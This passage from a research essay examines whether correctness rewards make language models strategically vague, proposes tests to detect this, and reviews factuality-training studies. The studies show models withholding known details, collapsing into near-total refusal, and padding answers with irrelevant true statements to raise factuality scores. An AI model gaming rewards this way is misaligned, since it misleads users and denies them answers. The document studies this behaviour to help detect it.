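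Outside such cases, developers' written rules discourage vagueness. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude generally to avoid being "deliberately vague", and adds that openly declining to answer need not be vague. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant not to mislead users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Giving only the century when the day is known could break either rule.

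These rules matter for training because developers can use them to instruct raters and model judges, but a rater can apply them only by knowing what the model knows. The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, also ranked the outcomes of answering a question from best to worst, starting with a confident right answer, followed by hedged answers and abstentions, and ending with a confident wrong answer. The ranking had no separate place for a right but imprecise answer, so a rater could have treated a confident "the nineteenth century" as the best outcome.

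### How far ratings can offset a correctness reward

The fifth premise, that nothing else in training counteracts vagueness, looks weakest for short factual questions. A vague answer to a question about a date is obviously incomplete, and raters and judges tend to penalise incomplete answers. But pressure towards precision produces the right level of detail only if it is neither too weak nor too strong.

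In the earlier example of a minor historical figure, the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right about the day, 70% about the year and 98% about the century. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for any true answer, and training adds a preference score of *w* times the answer's informativeness on Ellinger and Groh's scale. A rater who can't check the date gives this preference score to both true and false answers, so an answer that is right with probability *p* and has informativeness *I* earns *p* + *wI* on average. A rater who checks gives the preference score only to true answers, so the average becomes *p*(1 + *wI*).

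| Answer | No checking, *w* = 0.5 | No checking, *w* = 1 | No checking, *w* = 2 | Checking, *w* = 1 | Checking, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.70 | 1.20 | **2.20** | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Year | 0.97 | **1.24** | 1.78 | 1.08 | **1.45** |
| Century | **1.07** | 1.16 | 1.34 | **1.16** | 1.33 |

Without checking, the year scores highest only when *w* is between about 0.78 and 1.08. With a weaker preference for precision the model names the century, and with a stronger one it guesses the day. The range depends on how much the model knows, so a weight that works for one question will be wrong for others. With checking, the year scores highest for any *w* above about 1.4, because a guess at the day is usually wrong and wrong answers get no reward.

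Real raters don't score answers by this formula, but the shop experiments illustrate the same difference. Raters who learn the truth can reward precise answers without also rewarding made-up ones. When *RLHS* let the simulated customer see how a purchase had turned out before rating the conversation, satisfaction and purchase quality both rose.

The premise is more plausible for long answers to open questions. A rater may not notice that a response covering ten aspects of a subject is vague about all of them, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to prefer such responses. Graders that count supported claims also give general claims full credit. For such answers, the preference reward and the correctness reward may therefore both favour many safe, general statements.

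## How to tell strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty

Suppose a developer trains a model with a grader that accepts any true answer, and the model starts answering "the 1870s" where it used to give full dates. The answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the correct date, so distinguishing strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty requires evidence about what the model could have answered and what its training rewarded.

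### Four tests

Strategic vagueness should pass all of these tests:

- Ability: the model can give the finer answer when someone asks for it.
- Confidence: the model's own confidence supported the finer answer.
- Control: coarse answers became more common under the reward than in a comparable model trained without it.
- Reversal: coarse answers become less common when the reward changes to pay for precision.

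Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use the term "strategic vagueness" differently, for weasel words, equivocation and excessive hedging.

The ability test is the simplest. If a model says that someone was born in the 1870s, an experimenter can ask for the year. One correct reply is weak evidence that the model knew the year, because a model that knows only the decade will guess correctly about one time in ten. The experimenter needs to ask several times and about many people.

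Repeated sampling can also be used to estimate a model's confidence. Ellinger and Groh, for example, sample 20 answers to a question and look for the most specific value that at least 16 of them share. If the model was trained on a correctness reward, the researcher has to ask for the exact date. A model that has learned to answer "the 1870s" might do so all 20 times when asked "When was she born?", and it would then seem unable to give anything more specific than the decade.

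A model that is confident in a specific year but answers "the 1870s" is withholding a more precise answer, even if that year is wrong.

It is harder to say how confident a model should be before it gives a specific answer. In the earlier example of a minor historical figure, the model is 70% likely to be right about the year. Naming only the century is honest caution if the threshold is 80% confidence, but strategic vagueness if it is 60%. Experimenters should therefore choose the threshold before they see the results.

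Sampling can also miss knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports strong evidence that models encode more facts than they express. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal representations whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so they added the correct answer themselves to see how the classifier scored it. If a model encodes a date but no prompt elicits it, the model fails the ability test, and its coarse answers are not strategic in the sense used here.

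For the control test, developers would train two copies of the same model in the same way, except that only one would receive the correctness reward. Training the other copy with a grader that accepts only full dates would encourage it to guess, so the comparison would exaggerate how vague the correctness reward had made the first copy.

The comparison should count only questions on which the starting model was confident of a more precise answer. Suppose the rewarded model gives vague answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, and the starting model was confident of the year on 100 of those. If the control gives vague answers to 40 questions on which the starting model was confident of the year, the reward accounts for about 60 strategically vague answers, not 300.

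The reversal test checks whether the coarse answers depend on what is rewarded. Goldsmith and colleagues did something similar when they paid students more for precise answers. For a model, a successful reversal would also rule out the possibility that the earlier training had simply damaged its memory for dates. The experimenter should measure the change with questions about people who did not appear in the retraining questions, since retraining might teach the model new dates.

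A failed reversal is harder to interpret. If the model has stopped giving full dates altogether, training has none to reinforce, so the model may keep answering "the 1870s" even when the full date would earn a higher reward.

### Three models that say "the 1870s"

The first two tests concern what a model knows, the other two concern the effect of its training, and both pairs are needed. Suppose three models each say that Einstein was born in "the 1870s". The first does not know the year. The second knows the year but learned from a correctness reward to give the decade. The third also knows the year but is answering a user who asked whether Einstein was born before or after the American Civil War, which ended in 1865.

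| Test | Does not know the year | Knows it, but coarseness paid | User needs only the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right year when asked | Only by luck | Yes | Yes |
| Is confident of the year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is coarser than the control | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Becomes finer when precision pays | Possibly, by guessing | Yes | Possibly |

The model that does not know the year could pass both tests about training. Rewarding true answers may have taught it to stop inventing years, and rewarding precision could lead it to invent them again.

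The model answering the Civil War question passes both tests about knowledge, but its answer follows Grice's maxim of Quantity because the user doesn't need the exact date. A control model would probably answer the same way. Experimenters can avoid this case by specifying the precision they want in the question, such as "On what day, month and year was she born?", while still grading any true answer as correct.

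Only the model that knows the year and was rewarded for coarse answers passes all four tests. Even so, no single answer from it proves that the reward caused the vagueness, because the model might have learned from its fine-tuning examples to give decades. Only the comparison with a control can rule that out.

### Vague messages in the laboratory

Economists can identify strategic vagueness in people more easily, because they can decide what each person knows. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2010, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2011), Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters had 96 participants play a game in pairs. In each pair, a leader and then a follower decided whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was 0, 0.75 or 1.5. The table shows what a player earned in points.

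| Project's value | Neither contributes | Both contribute | Only this player contributes | Only the other player contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 90 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 180 | 60 | 160 |

At the middle value, 0.75, both players do better if both contribute, but each can earn 10 points more by leaving the other to contribute alone. A selfish follower who knows the value is 0.75 will not contribute. One who thinks 0.75 and 1.5 are equally likely should contribute, because doing so is as likely to gain 20 points as to lose 10. This gives the leader a reason to hide the value when it is 0.75.

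In some groups, the leader had to send the follower a message naming one value, which could be false. In others, the leader could also name several values, as in "0.75 or 1.5", or send a blank message. When the value was 0.75, leaders sent these messages:

| Message | Only precise messages allowed | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A single false value | 72% | 32% |
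| Several values, or blank | Not available | 40% |

In Serra-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, leaders replaced lies with vague messages, while the share of their messages that gave the exact truth stayed the same. The researchers explain this by supposing that people dislike lying but don't mind being vague. A grader that penalises false answers and accepts vague ones would give a model a similar incentive, even if the model had no dislike of lying.

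When the value was 1.5 and leaders had nothing to hide, 19% of their messages were vague, well below the 40% figure. But leaders also sent vague or blank messages 33% of the time when the value was 0. The follower's decision could not affect the leader's earnings in that case, so many of these leaders may not have cared what they sent. The fall in false messages from 72% to 32% is therefore better evidence of strategy than the amount of vagueness.

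This design settles the questions of ability and confidence in advance, because the leader could see the value on the screen and could always send it. The experimenters also varied whether the truth was convenient from round to round. Testing ability and confidence takes much more work with language models, because nobody can put a fact into a model's memory and be equally sure that the model has it.

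Followers mostly failed to notice the strategy. When the leader had contributed, followers contributed 87% of the time after the message "1.5", 79% after a blank message and 71% after "0.75 or 1.5", differences that were not statistically significant. Serra-Garcia and colleagues calculate that followers should not have contributed after "0.75 or 1.5". Players had some chance to learn what vague messages tended to mean because they had a record of the true values in their earlier rounds, which chatbot users rarely have.

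### A habit or a choice

The leaders chose what to send each time, but training could make a model vague without any such choice. If "the 1870s" scores well, it could become the model's usual reply to questions about dates even if the model never considers the exact date or how a grader would mark it. Both this model and one that deliberately withheld the date could pass all four tests, so the tests cannot show whether a model is vague by habit or by choice.

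One way to tell them apart is to change the payoffs described in the prompt without training the model further. A model that is vague in order to score higher should give more specific answers as soon as it is told that exact dates score higher. Vagueness from habit would be more likely to persist. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that may also help. A model that works out "14 March 1879" and then answers "the 1870s" had the date available when it chose the decade. Reasoning that never mentions the date is weaker evidence that the model didn't have it, because the written reasoning may be incomplete.

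*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose imprecise messages when imprecision benefits them. It used a game that the economists Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, but the model does best if the receiver's choice is too high by a fixed amount, *b*.

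If the receiver believed exact messages, the model sending them would always gain by exaggerating. Coarse messages can remove that incentive. Suppose the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.12 above the true number (*b* = 0.12). The most informative arrangement that gives the sender no reason to lie then has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", and the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. If the true number is exactly 0.26, the sender wants an estimate of 0.38, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers 0.13 when the true number is lower and 0.63 when it is higher, so it never gains by lying. A smaller *b* allows more intervals, up to seven when *b* is 0.01.

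The eight models in the study hardly ever used coarse messages on their own. Most reported the exact number plus *b*, so a model given 0.50 would report 0.62. Adding *b* gains nothing against a receiver who has learned to subtract it. Instructions to maximise the payoff made little difference.

When the prompt told the models how many intervals to use, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and condition. The other four models almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were able to use the coarse strategy but did not use it unless asked.

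This is some evidence against deliberate vagueness in current models, but little evidence about habits, because nobody had trained these models on the game's payoffs. Working out the right intervals is also much harder than replacing a date with a decade. Prompts can affect other kinds of evasive language too. Liang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step, or describing a conflict of interest, encouraged some of the misleading forms of speech they studied.

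### Lists of answers from fine to coarse

All four tests depend on measuring grain correctly, and a poor measure can reverse a result. In one version of the game, GPT-5.5 named the correct seven intervals in 80% of its messages. The program that Hasani Balyani and colleagues had planned to use read only the first number in each message, such as the 7 in "Interval 7" or the 0.51 in "[0.51, 0.74]". By that measure, the model distinguished only two intervals. A corrected program raised the count to six.

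Dates are among the easiest answers to measure for specificity. Ellinger and Groh use fixed rules to recognise a date and label it as a day, month, year, decade or century. Most other answers have no such obvious scale, so researchers need to build one.

Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a benchmark of 12,452 questions with answers listed from specific to coarse. They took existing questions and answers, looked up short descriptions of the people and things involved, and had PaLM 2 write progressively coarser answers. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. They checked 358 answers to 124 of the questions by hand and found them all correct. But in about 6% of cases an answer was too obvious to be informative, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer, and about 9% had problems with the ordering.

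On the benchmark, PaLM 2 was not vague by default. When the large version answered in the ordinary way, 49.5% of its answers matched the most specific answer on the list, 5.6% matched only a less specific one, and 44.9% matched none. So when it missed the most specific answer, it was wrong about eight times as often as it was correct but less specific. A correctness reward would have to overcome this tendency to be wrong rather than less specific before it could make such a model vague.

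The model seemed to have coarse knowledge even of obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues tested a method called DRAG, which combines several sampled answers into one. With DRAG, accuracy at the finest level fell steeply for more obscure subjects, but accuracy stayed fairly steady when a match at any level on the list counted as correct.

Some of this apparent knowledge could be guesswork. Yona and colleagues point out that a model might guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, but would be much less likely to guess the city. A correct coarse answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct specific one.

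The lists also give a level only to correct answers, so they can show whether a model has started giving more answers such as "England", but not whether its wrong answers have become coarser too. Yona and colleagues introduce their idea with dates of birth, but none of the benchmark's 16 kinds of question has a date as its answer. The questions cover topics such as birthplaces, authors, spouses and owners.

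Similarity to the most specific reference answer is a poor substitute for a list. Yona and colleagues measured it with BLEURT, a program that scores similarity in meaning. Answers that matched the most specific reference scored 0.83 on average. Correct but less specific answers scored 0.28, almost the same as wrong answers, which scored 0.26.

### Scoring grain without a list

Granuscore, from Ellinger and colleagues, can score how specific any English text is, including wrong answers. It uses a model that represents words and phrases as points in a space, with general terms near the centre and specific ones farther out. The model learned this arrangement from WordNet, a database that organises English nouns from general to specific. Granuscore measures a phrase's distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference terms. A second model, trained on the GRANOLA lists,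 turns these measurements into a score. The final score shows where the phrase would rank among about 119,000 WordNet nouns.

For a sentence, Granuscore splits the text into phrases and averages their scores.

| Sentence | Granuscore |
|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29.3 |
| Tony Hawk was born in California. | 40.3 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 54.8 |
| A skateboarder was born in the United States. | 74.5 |

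Averaging can give the same answer different scores. The last two sentences give the same answer to the question of where Tony Hawk was born, but their scores differ by about 20 points, which is more than the difference between the scores for "California" and "the United States". A model could therefore appear to become vaguer just by mentioning the subject of the question differently.

Ellinger and colleagues tested Granuscore in three settings. On GRANOLA lists not used in its training, it correctly ordered 89% of pairs of answers to the same question and 84% of pairs drawn from across the whole set. They expected the introductions of scientific papers to be coarser than the discussions of related work, and Granuscore rated them that way in 69% of 978 papers. They also used it to help predict people's ratings of how specific sentences from reviews, tweets and news articles were. Granuscore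 and sentence length together explained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the variation in those ratings than sentence length alone.

Ellinger and colleagues acknowledge that none of this compares Granuscore directly with human judgments of grain. They also warn that it may work less well on subjects that WordNet covers poorly. It may also be less reliable on dates, because the GRANOLA lists it learned from contain no questions about them.

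### How far people and programs agree

Ellinger and Groh studied how to fine-tune models to match the specificity of their answers to their confidence. As part of that work, they gave two annotators 200 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was more specific, regardless of whether it was correct. The annotators could also say that the answers were equally specific, that they could not be compared, or that at least one was an abstention.

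The annotators agreed on 68% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that they would have agreed on about 29% of the pairs by chance. People can evidently judge how specific an answer is, but they often disagree, even when comparing only two short answers.

The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. They judged 162 of the pairs comparable, including those with equally fine-grained answers. The table shows how well each automatic measure matched the labels for those 162 pairs.

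| Measure | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count | 70% | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Luna as a judge | 75% | 0.57 |

On all 200 pairs, the judge's kappa was 0.62. Granuscore's result is weak, because the annotators labelled 80 of the 162 pairs as equally fine, so a program that always gave that label would have agreed with them on 49% of the pairs.

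Surprisingly, counting words worked better than Granuscore, even though word count was no better than chance at putting the short phrases in GRANOLA in order. Longer sentences often contain finer details, but they can also just contain more claims. For example, adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" gives more information without making the skateboarder or the competition more specific.

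In the control test, random errors in measuring specificity will mostly make a difference between the rewarded model and its control harder to detect. Errors that depend on answer length could create a difference where none exists. Some correctness rewards also encourage shorter answers, and a measure that counts words could wrongly score these as less specific. Questions about dates avoid this problem because fixed rules can distinguish a day from a decade in an answer of any length.

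## What happened when models were trained for factual accuracy

Developers have trained several models with rewards for factual accuracy, and many of those models then made fewer false claims, often by saying less. Some made fewer claims, some declined to answer more often, and some filled their responses with true statements that nobody had asked for. In a few published examples, a model also replaced a specific claim with a more general one, but none of the studies counted how often this happened.

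### Fewer claims

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an unusually strict reward. A response earned 0 if a checking model found any contradiction between it and a set of web pages, and 1 otherwise. The checking model was instructed not to count missing information as an error.

Each extra claim is another chance to lose this reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a response with ten claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and a response with twenty earns it 36% of the time. Less specific claims are also safer. Suppose a biography of the minor historical figure from earlier is certain to be correct except for the date of birth, and the checker catches every error. Its expected reward is 0.20 if it gives the exact day of birth, 0.70 if it gives only the year, 0.98 if it gives only the century, and 1.00 if it leaves out the date.

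Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on factual questions that people had put to chatbots. After training, the average number of claims in the biographies it wrote fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims that disappeared were false, so the model had learned fairly well which of its claims were unreliable. But these counts don't measure whether the remaining correct claims were as specific as before.

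The model could have scored at least as well by also dropping most of its correct claims. Chen and colleagues say the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this. In a separate comparison, a weak penalty of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while a penalty of 0.003 kept them informative. So another part of training can keep a correctness reward from making answers uninformative.

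*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* describes training without this penalty. A long answer earned a reward of 1 only if every claim had support, and lost up to 0.2 if a judge model found it short on information. A full answer therefore earned more on average than a bare one only if it lowered the chance that every claim had support by less than 20 percentage points. The table shows the results for two small reasoning models. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were true.

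| Task and model | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Open factual questions, MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Open factual questions, Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document, MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
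| Questions about a supplied document, Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

After training, Qwen3-4B made half as many claims in its biographies, but the number of true claims rose, even though it refused to write roughly 30% of the biographies. On open questions, where most claims were already true, both models' answers lost more true claims (five or six per answer) than false ones.

When MiMo-7B answered questions about a supplied document, it dropped more than half of its true claims. Ignorance can't explain this, because the model could read the answer in the document. Some of those claims may have been padding, but this is the best evidence in these studies that a correctness reward can make a model leave out information it has.

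The researchers tried two other ways to make the answers fuller. The first gave a bonus to any response that a judge model found more informative than the original model's. It didn't raise the number of claims much, perhaps because the original responses contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original response, which made the answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy on all three kinds of task.

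Training for accuracy doesn't always reduce the number of claims. FactAlign, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, labels a response as good if it scores above the model's own average on a measure that credits up to 100 supported claims. When they tested the released model on 190 prompts, it made about 45 claims per response, almost the same number as the model it was trained from. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per response, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. Either better recall or less specific claims could explain this result.

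### More abstention

Abstention provides the clearest evidence that models learn the behavior a reward favors. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on factual questions with retrieved documents. They trained separate copies with different rewards for abstaining, but in every copy a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns 2*p* − 1 points on average. If abstaining earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected score when *p* > (1 + *a*)/2.

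| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if *p* is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each increase in the reward for abstaining led to more abstentions, fewer errors and fewer correct answers. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced errors by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points, so the second increase removed more correct answers than errors.

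Chen and colleagues trained a model with a strict reward that gives full marks to "I don't know", since that answer contradicts nothing. On PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less famous subjects, the trained model abstained 55% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, so it mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. To check whether it could still answer the questions, they told the models to guess instead of abstaining. Accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had kept its knowledge.

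Training can also make models abstain far too often. KnowRL's reward favours abstaining whenever the model is less than two-thirds likely to be right. Amatya and colleagues ran KnowRL several times. Some runs began with a "cold start", a round of supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning, and some used the learning rate in KnowRL's published code, which is ten times the rate in its paper.

| Run | Refusals in the first fifth of training | Refusals in the last fifth |
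|---|---|---|
| Cold start, lower learning rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| No cold start, lower learning rate | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| Cold start, higher learning rate | 0.9% | 98.4% |
| No cold start, higher learning rate | 65.2% | 100.0% |

In each of the last three runs, the model learned to abstain, which was the behavior rewarded on hard questions, although Amatya and colleagues describe these runs as collapses. The run without a collapse ended with an average total reward of about −0.64, while always abstaining would have scored 1 point per question. Fine-tuning had made refusals very rare, and at the lower learning rate the model never learned to refuse.

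With a cold start and the higher learning rate, refusals went from under 1% of responses to nearly all of them. Coarse answers also seem to be rare at first, but the refusal result suggests that this would do little to stop training from making them common. They may still be harder to learn than refusals, because a model can refuse every question in the same words but has to find a different coarse answer for each.

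Refusals can also inflate a score. The released version of KnowRL appears to raise accuracy on SimpleQA from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the calculation leaves out refusals. On the 500 questions Amatya and colleagues used, refusals rose from 10% to 93% and correct answers fell from nine to two.

FLAME, which rewards claim precision, had a much milder effect. Before this training, the model attempted 188 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and got 34 right. Afterward, it attempted 149 and got 32 right, which raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 18% to 21%. It gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones, a reasonable trade for a user who would rather get no answer than a false one.

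Models seem to learn caution first. In the December 2025 study of short and long answers, MiMo-7B's error rate on trivia questions fell steeply in the first 40 steps of training, and its accuracy rose substantially only after that. Refusing earned a reward of only 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Refusals could also depend on an instruction in the prompt. When half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, it stopped refusing altogether once the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts.

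### True but irrelevant claims

Rewards that count supported claims create a different problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compares several versions of such a reward for training Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest rewards factuality alone, and the others add bonuses for detail, relevance or both. A response earns the relevance bonus if a judge model prefers it to the original model's response. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, another judge, preferred the trained model's response to the original's.

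| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail bonus | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

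According to the paper's introduction, a reward for factuality alone can make responses much shorter and less detailed. In this comparison, however, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Detail fell earlier, when supervised fine-tuning on whichever of ten responses had the highest claim precision cut supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then more than reversed that drop.

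The model rewarded for factuality and detail looks best in the table on claim precision and detail level, but GPT-4o judged its responses the worst. The researchers read the responses and found that the model had raised both numbers by adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model that had little information about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave a long, accurate account of immigration law.

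Amatya and colleagues found the same behaviour when they reproduced this method, which they call FactGRPO. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model responded that it wasn't sure it had any information, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The response scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

General statements like these differ from coarse answers, though the two are easy to confuse. A coarse answer follows from the precise answer it replaces, but "Garden designers consider the soil" doesn't follow from any fact about Suarez's life and gives the user no information about Suarez in particular.

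The reproduction shows that irrelevant claims raise the reward, but it is weaker evidence that training increased them. In biographies, the average number of supported but irrelevant claims per response fell from about 1.4 before training to 1.1 after. On a broader set of questions, it rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. These figures probably overstate the number of irrelevant claims, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the labels that marked a claim as irrelevant. The reproduction also used about a tenth of the original amount of reinforcement learning, so the model had less opportunity to learn to add such claims.

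### How much of the change came from the reward

Most of these methods use supervised fine-tuning before the reward, and that stage can change a model's answers more than the reward does. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with all five methods and tested it after each stage, which let them separate the two effects. The table shows the final results.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Claim precision | SimpleQA abstentions | SimpleQA correct |
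|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 81.2% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 85.1% | 3.2% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 81.3% | 3.2% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 82.2% | 3.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 41.4% | 5.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

FAITH has the highest claim precision, but its biographies average three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They were already this short after supervised fine-tuning, before the model had received any reward. The fine-tuning examples were the short reference answers from trivia datasets, and the model used the same format for biographies. FAITH's reward could also encourage short answers, since it accepts any answer that the reference answer contains, but it didn't cause this drop in length.

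Amatya and colleagues therefore consider the training examples a more direct explanation than the reward, which had little effect afterwards and did not restore longer answers. A three-word answer can still be specific, so FAITH is an extreme example of a model making fewer claims rather than less specific ones.

FAITH's precision also depends on how responses with no checkable claims are scored. On the broader set of questions, it gave many such responses, and each counted as zero. Its precision there was 10%, or 78% without those responses.

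FactGRPO's large drop in abstentions also came from fine-tuning. The model abstained on 41.6% of SimpleQA questions after fine-tuning and 41.4% after reinforcement learning. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model got 18 more right than the untrained model, but about 380 more wrong. Across all the methods with a separate fine-tuning stage, the stage after fine-tuning changed accuracy on short questions by less than 1 percentage point and claim precision by less than 3 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

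However, I am cautious about concluding that rewards hardly matter, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and often trained for less time than the original developers. With the full amount of training, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised claim precision from 56% to 68%. Wei and colleagues' abstention results also depended strongly on the reward.

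FLAME shows how fine-tuning and rewards can each affect helpfulness. Its developers reported that it made Llama-2 70B more factual without making it less helpful. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME at the same size and also built a standard version with ordinary fine-tuning and preference training.

| Training of Llama-2 70B | Factual score on biographies | Win rate against the standard version |
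|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.9 | 26.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning and preference training | 51.6 | 50.0% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning | 54.6 | 19.3% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning and preference training | 54.2 | 37.7% |

When Amatya and colleagues replicated FLAME, it improved factuality over the standard version by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. They did not reproduce the claim about helpfulness, as a judge model preferred FLAME's responses only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. FLAME was already behind after fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its own answers to factual questions instead of human-written ones. Less specific answers could explain part of the gap, but nobody measured that. Amatya and colleagues also had to use different reward models because FLAME's developers never released theirs.

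### Coarser claims

The most suggestive examples of coarser claims come from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Stating a fact with probability *p* of being true earns 5*p* − 3 points on average, so the model should state it only if *p* is above 60%. For the minor historical figure, stating the day would earn −2.0 points on average, the year 0.5 and the century 1.9, while leaving out the date would earn 0.

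Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so Kang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the score. One that they had trained on GPT-3.5's responses gave far too much credit to claims about unfamiliar subjects, because it had learned from highly rated examples that it had no way to verify. They therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on responses from Llama-2 7B itself. Subjects unfamiliar to Llama-2 7B were also unfamiliar to this reward model, so it learned that responses on unfamiliar subjects usually score badly.

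| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative reward model led to far fewer false facts, and the number of true facts stayed the same or rose at every level of familiarity. Kang and colleagues also observed that responses became less informative as subjects became less familiar. In one of their examples, a summary of the film *The Whales of August*, the model set the story in "the fictional town of Eastport, Maine" and named the two sisters as Sarah and Susanna before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it wrote of "two elderly sisters living together in Maine."

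The trained model gave a less specific location, replacing a town with a state, and left out the sisters' names. Both changes look like good calibration. The second sister is called Libby in the film, so at least one of the details it left out was wrong.

Another of their examples is harder to explain that way. Llama-2 7B had learned a lot about *The Hobbit*, and before reinforcement learning its summary correctly began in the year 2941 of the Third Age, with Gandalf visiting Bilbo at home in Hobbiton. Afterwards, the summary gave no year and placed Bilbo's home in the Shire, the region that contains Hobbiton. This is consistent with strategic vagueness, because the model had been able to give the finer details. But the example is a single sentence, the new version also adds a detail (the name of the actor who plays Bilbo), and the model might have worded it differently on another attempt.

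The steady number of true facts doesn't show whether the model retreated to vaguer answers or became better calibrated, because a bare year and a full date each count as one true fact. Researchers would need to check whether the model still gave precise answers about the facts it could state precisely before training.

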